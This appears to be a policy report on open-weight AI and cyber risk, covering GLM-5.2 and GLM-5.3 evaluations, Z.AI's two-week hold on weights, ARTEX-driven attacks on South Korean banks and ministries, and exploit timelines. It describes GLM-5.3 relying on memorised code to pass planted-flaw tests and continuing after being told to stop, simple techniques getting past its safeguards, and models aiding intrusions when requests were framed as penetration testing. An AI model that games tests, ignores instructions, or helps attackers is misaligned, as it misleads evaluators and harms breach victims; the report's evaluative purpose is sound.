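SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which has both harmless and harmful applications. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

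SaferAI's finding of zero refusals seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious questions. SaferAI probably gave the model tasks rather than questions, as CAISI did with ExploitBench, where the model also never refused. If this explains the difference, GLM-5.2's safety training had taught it to recognise requests that sound criminal, and it would seldom refuse someone who described only the technical work.

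UK AISI also reported that safeguards barely interfered when it ran 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It estimated that an attempt at its 32-step simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

GLM-5.2's main limitation was that it could not finish long attacks. Irregular ran the weights itself for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) and found that the model could solve difficult single problems, including ones that required several steps and low-level debugging. It completed none of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench, where it often got through the early stages and then lost track of the task. Because the model rarely refused requests, this limitation protected against misuse more than its refusals did, and a later version could remove it.

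The Next Web also reports that Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer questions from TechCrunch, a technology news site. Yet Z.AI helped write the general framework by Tse and colleagues.

### Why Z.AI held back GLM-5.3

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

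The company's own scores support its concern. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws in source code and triggers them, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, about as high as any other model. Anthropic's restricted-access Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 but well below Mythos 5's 78.0%.

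On a third benchmark, ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 105 of 869 tasks, compared with 36 for Kimi K3. The label "2h" on this result refers to an adjusted time limit, not two hours on a clock. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, explains that Z.AI adjusted each model's limit for how fast the model produces text, so that slower models were not at a disadvantage.

Part of the improvement was deliberate, since Z.AI had trained the model in simulated environments to find flaws. Its skill at exploiting flaws grew faster than the company had expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes this to the training, which rewarded success on security tasks in general. The hold was therefore partly a response to a risk Z.AI had created in training, when it could still have chosen different tasks.

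### The partners and the 2,436 flaws

During the hold, Z.AI gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which uses Z.AI's Chinese name, lists the organisations that had already worked with the company to test the model. Those listed are all Chinese and include Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab.

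Access for everyone else is less clear. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a limited release to trusted partners. But the DeepLearning.AI article lists coding subscriptions from $18 a month and a paid API, and gives a general ability score from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Ordinary customers, and therefore outside evaluators, could probably use the hosted model for at least part of the hold.

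SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.AI and its Chinese partners had used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity. Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high, but SemiAnalysis gives the same figure and wording as SC Media. The affected software includes the Linux kernel, which most servers run, and products from VMware and Apache. The flaws had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years on average, and the oldest dated from 1981.

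Z.AI also opened a public ledger of the flaws. According to news.baeke.info (2026), the ledger listed 53 as disclosed and 2,383 as under embargo at launch. Details of the embargoed flaws stayed secret while maintainers worked on fixes. The company offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

The model had found many flaws before the hold began, but these numbers don't measure how many the hold helped to fix. If maintainers had started on all 2,383 at launch, they would have had to fix 170 to 217 a day to finish before the weights came out. Some maintainers had presumably heard about the flaws earlier, and others may have needed months to fix them. Z.AI does not appear to have published a count of the flaws fixed by the time the weights were released, which would have been the most direct measure of how much the hold helped defenders.

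### When the weights came out

Sources disagree about when the hold ended. noze, which checked the Hugging Face repository on 2 September, says Z.AI published the weights on 25 August, three days before its deadline. The DeepLearning.AI article suggests a later date, since it reports the release of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, whose weights came out on 26 August, but lists the weights of GLM-5.3 itself as still to come. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives the delay as two weeks, which would mean 28 August.

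The repository is the most direct evidence, so 25 August is the better date. It is not certain, because the date shown may be when the developer created the repository privately, before opening it to the public. The newsletter may also have been out of date. The hold lasted 11 days, the same as Kimi K3's, if the earlier date is right, and 14 days if the later one is.

### What the hold produced

No independent safety evaluation of GLM-5.3 seems to have appeared before its weights were released. CAISI published the first government evaluation on 17 September, 34 days after the hosted launch, the same interval as for GLM-5.2.

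| | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted launch | 13 June | 14 August |
| Weights | 16 June | 25 or 28 August |
| Hold, in days | 3 | 11 or 14 |
| CAISI's publication | 17 July | 17 September |
| Days from hosted launch to CAISI's publication | 34 | 34 |
| Days from weights to CAISI's publication | 31 | 23 or 20 |

Holding the weights back longer shortened the wait between their release and CAISI's results by 8 to 11 days, but CAISI itself was no faster. At this pace, Z.AI would have had to hold the weights for more than 34 days for CAISI's results to come out before them. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 within 25 days of the hosted launch, so a hold of about four weeks might have been enough for it to warn Z.AI privately.

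The match is partly a coincidence. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3's hacking ability, while its report on GLM-5.2 also covered general ability, biology and hijacking. CAISI may have waited for the weights, as its method with GLM-5.2 required. In that case, the assessment took 20 to 23 days and the hold gave CAISI no extra testing time. Z.AI could have avoided this by giving CAISI the weights early, but there is no sign that it did.

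Z.AI had promised to use the two weeks for "safety evaluation and hardening". In the documents released with the weights, noze found new information about the licence and the benchmark methods, but it mentions no results from the safety evaluation. Nobody appears to have compared the model that Z.AI served on 14 August with the weights it published, so it is unknown whether the company changed anything.

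Some users noticed that GLM-5.3 refused more requests than GLM-5.2. In *More refusals than 5.2*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one complained that it refused in the same language and with the same reasoning as Claude. The user attributed this to Z.AI training the model on Claude's answers. If so, the refusals would date from before the hold, but a few complaints can't settle this. In later tests, the refusals did little to stop hacking.

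The licence is a more definite change. GLM-5.2 came with the standard MIT licence, which allows almost any use. GLM-5.3's licence is nearly the same, but it requires some companies that sell access to the model to pass a security review by Z.AI before using it commercially. The rule applies to those that, together with their affiliates, take in more than $10 billion over any 12 months. This goes further than Kimi K3's licence, which has no safety conditions. However, the rule affects only the largest cloud companies, not people who run the model privately, and Z.AI alone decides what the review covers.

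### Tests after the release

Anthropic published its own analysis on 29 September, at least 32 days after the weights were released. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against the protected versions of Claude. According to AsiaOne, Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

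Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has argued for restricting access to such models, so it had an interest in both findings. Organisations that don't sell a rival model later broadly supported them. Irregular tested the officially released weights and had published its results by 29 October. GLM-5.3 refused nothing and completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had completed none in the same framework. OpenAI's hosted GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

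Irregular also found a reason to be careful with scores for finding flaws. It had planted flaws in well-known open-source code and asked the model to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model had used code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw by comparison, but this would not help it find a flaw that had always been there. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Hosted models had also relied on remembered code, so the problem affects this kind of test in general.

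Japan's AI Safety Institute followed with its report on GLM-5.3 on 30 October, at least 63 days after the weights were released. Its two reports show how much a fast or careless evaluation can get wrong. On 2 October, it had concluded from a test of GLM-5.2 that advanced attack-building skills had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then ran GLM-5.3 on the same 41 ExploitBench tasks, and the newer model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2.

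The reason, according to the logs, was that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the program that scores attacks. The institute changed three settings that control how the test software handles the model's reasoning, then ran both GLM models again.

| ExploitBench, Japan's AI Safety Institute | Average score out of 16 | Tasks reaching the top level |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, first setup | 0.61 | Not reported |
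| GLM-5.3, corrected setup | 8.34 | 8 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2, corrected setup | 3.37 | 0 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 of 41 |

The figures come from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. The corrected score is 52% of the maximum, close to the 54.4% Z.AI announced in August, so the developer's own figure was about right on the first day. An independent tester using the wrong settings would have reported that the new model was almost harmless.

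GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution in seven of the eight top-level cases. Kimi K3 had not reached that stage in any task. The institute estimated that running all 41 tasks cost $679, or about $97 per successful attack. It tested Chrome's code engine without the sandbox that separates the engine from the rest of the computer, so these attacks would not have been enough to take over a machine. The flaws were also public, and the model may have seen descriptions of them in training.

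### GLM-5.3-Flash

GLM-5.3-Flash has 321 billion parameters, less than half of GLM-5.3's 753 billion. Z.AI released its weights on 26 August under the MIT licence, without the security-review clause and without announcing a safety hold. People had already been using the model on OpenRouter and other services under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who had made it. That gave outsiders some early access, but evaluators had little reason to safety-test an anonymous model.

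By 2 September, users had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the larger model 94,403 times. Irregular and the Japanese institute tested the larger model. It remains unclear how well Flash can hack, which matters a great deal for judging the delay to GLM-5.3. If Flash is much weaker, Z.AI was right to delay only the model that worried it. If Flash is nearly as good, a criminal could have started with it, using less hardware, and the delay would have protected very little.

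### Whether two weeks helped defenders

Z.AI justifies releasing the weights by arguing that attackers will get such tools anyway and defenders need their own. It wrote in its announcement that an open world "must also have an open shield". A month before GLM-5.3's launch, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The safeguards on American hosted models stopped them from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. A model that rarely refuses technical requests is useful to both defenders and attackers.

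Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took the opposite view on 17 August, three days into the hold. Linking to the GLM-5.3 launch page, Brockman warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI loses business to cheap open-weight models, and its own models had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, but the warning should still be judged on its merits. Tests published since then support its premise about GLM-5.3's hacking ability, but do not show how many more attacks followed.

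The DeepLearning.AI article suggested, based on Kimi K3's weak results on ExploitBench, that the alarm might be exaggerated. That was reasonable in August, but given the Japanese results since then, Kimi K3's weak showing is no longer a reason to feel reassured about GLM-5.3.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI accepts that defenders benefit but thinks they benefit more slowly than attackers. Papadatos told TechCrunch that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its methods in a week. On this view, a two-week hold mostly helps organisations that could already act quickly, such as large software companies and the security firms that Z.AI chose as partners. It does much less for a hospital that has to wait for a supplier's fix, test it and then install it.

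The hold also reduced only part of the risk. Anyone with the weights can run the same model on the same 269 projects and may find some of the flaws still under embargo, or look for new ones in software that Z.AI and its partners never examined. Fasano and colleagues describe a four-month head start that began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited access to it. Trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws before GLM-5.3 was released. Z.AI's delay was only two weeks, but its partners were Chinese companies, some of which may have had no access to Anthropic's programme. The two weeks may have been worth more to them.

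## Misuse after release: image generators and cyberattacks

A model's high score on a hacking test, or a copy on Hugging Face with its safeguards removed, shows that people have the means to do harm. There is much less evidence of actual harm. The evidence is strongest for image generators, because a sexual picture of a real person made without consent is itself the harm, and the people who make such pictures often share them. Harm from hacking is harder to document, because a hacker who uses a model still has to break into something and has good reason to hide which model helped.

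### Image and video generators

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, on 22 August 2022. Two days later, TechCrunch reported that the message board 4chan, where a copy had leaked early, already had threads devoted to AI-generated nude images of celebrities. Misuse was therefore documented within two days of the official release, and it may have begun before the release because the model had already leaked.

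Evidence of the most serious use took longer to emerge. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and works to have them taken down, reported that users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images to a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under UK law. The report came 14 months after Stable Diffusion's release, mostly because the abuse, which had begun earlier, took time to document.

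Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Their finding covers a whole class of models, so it doesn't show how soon after release any one model was misused. No comparable finding exists for hacking, where investigators have identified the model in only a few cases.

People also adapt image generators to imitate a specific person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants of this kind, 96% of which depicted women. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. These figures measure supply and interest, but not how many abusive pictures each variant produced, which may range from none to thousands.

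The same happened with video generators. Alibaba published the weights of Wan 2.1 on 25 February 2025, and 404 Media reported that within about a day hobbyists were using it to make pornography. That figure measures how quickly they adapted the model to sexual material, which is not necessarily misuse when the people shown are invented adults. The first pornographic video of a real person made without consent may have come later.

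KELA's test of DeepSeek's R1 was the quickest outside test of a language model after its release, and it took seven days. An evaluator who worked that fast, starting the day Stable Diffusion's weights were released, would still have published after the model was first misused.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking programs, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without permission, so attackers who use them don't need open weights.

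Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials were pointing to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements can both be true, because the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses in the AI-assisted attacks was new. Attackers could therefore have been using AI more often without exploiting the newly found flaws. The agency may also have received more incident reports in those three weeks.

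Most of the attention has gone to ARTEX, a program written for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. ARTEX lets an AI model do much of this work. When reports call ARTEX "open-source", they are describing the program's code, not the model it uses. Greig (2026) explains in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that it can work with hosted models such as Claude and GPT as well as with open-weight ones.

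The FBI issued its first alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the text, which dates malicious use to "at least August 2026" and lists ten affected sectors, from finance to healthcare. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one case, attackers compromised a cloud backup service, then tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 customers.

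A second FBI warning, on 5 December, covered the whole class of such programs. It described a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks", according to Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and that the FBI gave no victims' names or incident count.

### Which reports name a model

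Only some of these reports connect the attacks to an open-weight model.

| Source, 2026 | Models named | Harm described |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 7 October | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash mainly; also GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6 and Claude | Data stolen from South Korean financial firms |
| CrowdStrike, 29 October | DeepSeek, version not given, and another commercial model | Break-ins at foreign ministries |
| FBI, 13 November | DeepSeek's Flash models the most common | Attacks in ten sectors |
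| NCSC, 24 November | None; refers to "open models" | Incidents in several sectors |
| FBI, 5 December | None in ThreatRoundup's summary | Campaigns since at least October, with no victims named |

The FBI's November alert has the broadest evidence about which models attackers use. It drew on an analysis of ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. Chinese models were the most used, and DeepSeek's Flash family led by a wide margin. According to the FBI, attackers used these models because they were capable enough, relatively cheap, and had no observable safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing. Greig does not say how many installations the analysis covered or how investigators chose them. Attackers who left their servers exposed may also differ from those who hid them better.

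Other events of that autumn belong in neither group. A Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to US flights and problems at several large banks all came within days of the FBI's first alert. Stanton (2026) notes in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of these to ARTEX, or even to a cyberattack. In the same week, hackers used a flaw in a website-optimisation service to put malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organisations, but Stanton does not report that AI played any part. Counting every failure from those weeks as AI misuse would greatly inflate the total.

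### The attacks on South Korean banks

The best-documented case began in late September. The security company CrowdStrike found that someone had used ARTEX to break into South Korean financial firms and steal customers' data. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports that the attacker got into a loan-enquiry service at one bank and a system for employees' mobile devices at another. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000. The FBI later put the total at about 67,000.

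CrowdStrike could identify the models because the attacker had left folders of settings and AI session records open on the internet. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash was the main model behind ARTEX. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in a separate coding program, and asked Claude where to find groups that trade in stolen Korean data. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker's identity and the full extent of the breaches remain unconfirmed.

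DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash on 10 September, and the weights were available for download that day (Franzen, 2026). If "late September" means the 21st to the 30th, and the attacker used the model from the start, the misuse began 11 to 20 days after the weights were released. The delay can't have been more than 27 days, because CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October.

| Model | Weights date | Days to the Korean attacks |
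|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 10 September | 11–20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 25 or 28 August | 24–36 |

This attack had real victims, unlike PromptLock, the university prototype once listed as gpt-oss's first misuse. The figures are still upper bounds because earlier misuse may have gone unnoticed.

CAISI's quickest evaluation after a weights release took 20 or 23 days, so an equally fast evaluation of V4.1-Flash would probably have come out after the attacks began. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 4 to 13 days before the attacks, but the attacker still used the model. Even 13 days is little time for a bank to find and fix the weaknesses in its older systems.

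A second campaign had more serious targets but gives no usable figure for the delay between release and misuse. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) summarises CrowdStrike's findings on a group that targeted more than 200 organisations. Over 11 days from 17 October, CrowdStrike watched a single ARTEX server attack targets in at least 14 countries. The group broke deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, probably got into a third, and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East.

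CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM" as the models, but its summary doesn't give a version. The delay was 37 days if the DeepSeek model was V4.1-Flash, and much longer if it was an older model. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the AI agents' work, but no government or victim had publicly confirmed its account by early November.

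### Downloaded weights or a hosted service

These cases involve models with public weights, but the attackers may never have downloaded them. DeepSeek (2026) also offered V4.1-Flash as a hosted service from launch day. Neither Coker nor The Korea Times reports whether the South Korean attacker used the hosted service or downloaded the weights.

DeepSeek's hosted service would have been much easier to use than the downloaded weights, and few criminals would have rented a group of processors to avoid its low fees. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 276 gigabytes and need at least four specialised processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. DeepSeek charged at most $0.60 per million tokens outside peak hours. At that price, the 100 million tokens that UK AISI and CAISI allowed for each attempt at their simulated network attack would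 cost at most $60, or $120 at peak times.

If the attacker did use DeepSeek's service, withholding the weights would not have prevented the attacks. The immediate problem would have been weak safeguards on the hosted model, and DeepSeek could have strengthened them or closed the account. If the attacker used another company's servers, open weights mattered more, since that company could offer the model only because DeepSeek had published it. If the attacker ran the model privately, no one could have cut off access. The news reports leave out where the model ran, so the same stolen data could be evidence for three different policies.

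Stripped copies do not appear in any of these accounts. The FBI said DeepSeek was popular because its ordinary models did not refuse work described as penetration testing. GLM-5.2 had behaved much the same way in CAISI's tests. These attackers therefore did not need to wait for a stripped copy.

### Did open weights cause the rise?

The timing fits several explanations.

| Event, 2026 | Date |
|---|---|
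| ARTEX published | July or August |
| First malicious use of ARTEX, according to the FBI | By August |
| Z.AI releases the weights of GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash | 25–28 August |
| Start of the rise reported by the NCSC | September |
| DeepSeek releases the weights of V4.1-Flash | 10 September |

ThreatRoundup dates ARTEX's publication to July, and Greig dates it to August. Either way, criminals were misusing the program before V4.1-Flash existed, so they were using it with another model. The arrival of a free program that manages the whole attack could explain much of the rise even if the available models had stayed the same. Similarly, the NCSC writes that the tools these programs use "provide no new capability" to a typical attacker. It says the programs add speed, thoroughness and low cost.

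Attackers also had access to hosted models. Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal the keys that companies use to pay for AI models, then using those keys to pay for finding more. Greig quotes Amazon calling this a "self-sustaining operation". Even an expensive hosted model costs such a group nothing, which weakens the argument that attackers depend on cheap open ones. But a provider can cancel a stolen key once someone notices the charges, and safeguards on hosted models may block some requests.

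Open weights probably made some attacks cheaper and harder to interrupt. The FBI's finding that attackers preferred DeepSeek's models supports this, since most of them could have connected ARTEX to something else. The finding does not show how many attacks would have failed or never started without those models. Installation records could help answer this, because they can show whether ARTEX sent its requests to DeepSeek, another provider, or a machine the attacker controlled. Investigators have recovered such records in at least two campaigns. Comparing where requests went across many campaigns with the dates of new models would provide much better evidence than the fact that attacks rose in the same months as the releases.

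ARTEX's history shows how hard it is to withdraw a free tool. Its developer denied responsibility for the crimes and removed the program from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. The FBI cited an earlier count of just over 1,600, taken in early November, which was probably closer to a snapshot than a running total. The developer may have removed the program just as publicity about the Korean attacks was bringing it to a much larger audience.

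Ordinary good practice, such as protecting passwords and keys, could have prevented almost all the attacks the NCSC has seen. ARTEX also generates a lot of network activity that defenders can detect, though later programs may be harder to spot. Whatever part open models played, many victims had weaknesses that a patient human attacker could have found, but AI let attackers look for them everywhere with little effort.

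### Counting malicious applications

10a Labs searched GitHub for programs built on stripped copies and other uncensored models, and found 1,643. An AI classifier labelled 411 of them (25%) explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on missing safeguards. It labelled the other 1,232 ambiguous because they could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes.

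| Type of application | Share or number |
|---|---|
| General chatbots | 37% |
| Cybersecurity tools | 16% (257) |
| Document processing | 16% |
| Sexual role-play and stories | 92 applications |
| Dedicated malware generators | 9 applications |

The 25% figure is a share of public programs, not of attacks. 10a Labs did not look for victims, and no one but its author may ever have run a given program. GitHub users had given the 1,643 programs a total of just over 11,600 stars, which work like bookmarks. That is about seven per program, but more than a third of the stars went to 109 programs built on one uploader's models. Most of the rest seem to have attracted little interest, although stars measure attention better than use.

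The count also misses attackers who keep their code private, and a program with an alarming name may do nothing that a search engine could not. No human checked the classifier's labels. Even a correct label only describes what a program was designed to do, so a cybersecurity tool in the ambiguous group could do more damage than a program in the malicious group whose description exaggerates what it can do.

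ARTEX, the program most closely linked to real attacks in 2026, would count at most once in the 10a Labs survey, even though thousands of people may have installed it. The survey might have missed it entirely, because 10a Labs searched for programs built on uncensored models and attackers used ARTEX with ordinary DeepSeek models.

In mid-2024, developers published about 30 new applications a month that were built on models without safeguards. By late 2025, they published 140 to 188 a month. The increase began before an automated tool made safety training much easier to remove in November 2025, and before the supply of stripped copies grew. 10a Labs links the increase to the growth of services that make downloaded models easy to run.

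### Lambert's reassessment

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had long argued that warnings about their dangers were exaggerated. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called it a "total blessing" that open models took 6 to 18 months to reproduce closed laboratories' capabilities, because this left time to watch for danger. In early autumn 2026 he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, that its weights had been out for more than a month, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April.

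More reports of hacking followed, along with a run of critical flaws in widely used software, including the PHP flaws. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view, "but I'm nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period in which the software industry has to change how it works, at great expense. He also gave more credit to those who had predicted instability but not collapse.

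Lambert still objects to the strongest warnings. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, for example, said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Lambert thinks such language persuaded the US government that the model was a kind of cyber weapon. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step towards causing harm. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have had to put such a page online and get people to visit it.

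This is a good argument against treating a benchmark score as a forecast of damage. It applies less well to programs like ARTEX, which automate many of the steps between finding a weakness and stealing data. A month is also a short time for harm to become visible. The Korean attacks had probably begun when GLM-5.3's weights were about a month old, but CrowdStrike did not publish its findings until October. Careful intruders may go unnoticed for much longer.

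GLM-5.3's release is an imperfect guide to what would have happened in April for another reason. By late August, trusted defenders had used Mythos for more than four months and found over 10,000 flaws. If Mythos's weights had been public from the start, attackers would have had the same tool before that work was done. The limited damage after August may therefore be evidence that the delay helped, which would support Lambert's older argument for a gap between closed and open models better than his newer one. The gap was also shorter than he had hoped. About four and a half months passed between Anthropic's announcement and the release of the GLM-5.3 weights.

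Others thought the danger had arrived well before the autumn. Uren (2026), writing for the legal and security site Lawfare in June, argued that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate over access to Mythos moot, because it was too late to keep powerful hacking tools for well-intentioned users. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, a newsletter post, warned that criminals could adapt leading open-weight models to run long frauds, winning victims' trust over many conversations with little human supervision. A count of network break-ins would not include such frauds.

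The two sides disagree more about the size of the threat than about the remedy. The newsletter post recommends helping defenders adopt AI faster, even if that sometimes also gives attackers access to better hosted models. Lambert, too, sees open models as "providing balance". David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, is less confident that defenders can keep up. Martin reports Chismon's warning that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

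## How soon disclosed software flaws are exploited

The record of misuse for open-weight models is short and much of it is hidden, but software security has a longer record. Software makers disclose tens of thousands of flaws a year, and several organisations record when attackers first use them. A flaw's time to exploit is the number of days from its disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack, and is negative if the attack came first.

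### The life of a flaw

A flaw may sit in a program for years before anyone discovers it. When the process is orderly, a researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to the software's maker, who writes a patch, an update that fixes the flaw. The maker then discloses the flaw, usually along with the patch, and it gets an entry in CVE, the standard public catalogue of flaws. Someone writes an exploit, and an attacker uses it against a first victim. Meanwhile, organisations install the patch, which takes many of them months.

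Attackers often break this order by finding the flaw first and using it before a patch exists. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day. The patch can also come after the disclosure. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) found that, in a sample of 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019, the patch and the disclosure came on the same day in 59% of cases and were about nine days apart on average.

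Published figures for time to exploit use different pairs of dates. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, counts from the patch to the first known attack. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts from the CVE entry to the earliest evidence of an attack. The security company Rapid7 (2026) stops counting when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how fast the delay is shrinking, uses the earliest date it can find for an exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) and Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, measured when exploit code became public, whether or not anyone used it in an attack.

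| Source | Counts from | Counts to |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known attack |
| VulnCheck | CVE entry | Earliest evidence of an attack |
| Rapid7 | Publication of the flaw | Listing in CISA's catalogue |
| Zero Day Clock | CVE entry | Earliest date for an exploit |
| Householder and colleagues | Publication of the flaw | Public exploit code |
| Unit 42 | Patch | Public exploit code |

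The date of an attack is uncertain. According to its *Exploitation Timelines*, VulnCheck records when evidence of exploitation first became public, which may be long after the attack.

### Mandiant's series

The best-known figure comes from Mandiant, whose *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that on average the first attack came a week before the patch. The earlier figures come from press reports on Mandiant's studies. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* covers the two earliest periods, while Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* covers 2021 to 2023 and its *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* covers 2024.

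| Period | Mean time to exploit, in days |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

The security company Suzu Labs, in *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026), describes these numbers as the time from disclosure, while Kutscher gives the latest figure relative to the patch. That figure is negative when measured from the patch but could be positive when measured from disclosure. If patches in 2025 came an average of nine days after disclosure, as in the 2018–19 sample, the average first attack came two days after disclosure.

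Suzu Labs also writes that defenders had roughly two months to install a fix in 2018, but Mandiant's own study of the period contradicts this. Metrick and colleagues found that attackers had exploited 58% of the 60 flaws before a patch existed and another 27% within a month after it. The remaining 15% were exploited later, a few of them after many years. One flaw with a 2010 catalogue number was first seen being exploited in 2019. A nine-year delay is almost 3,300 days, which alone would raise the mean of 60 flaws by about 55 days. A mean of 63 days is therefore compatible with most of the flaws having been exploited before the patch.

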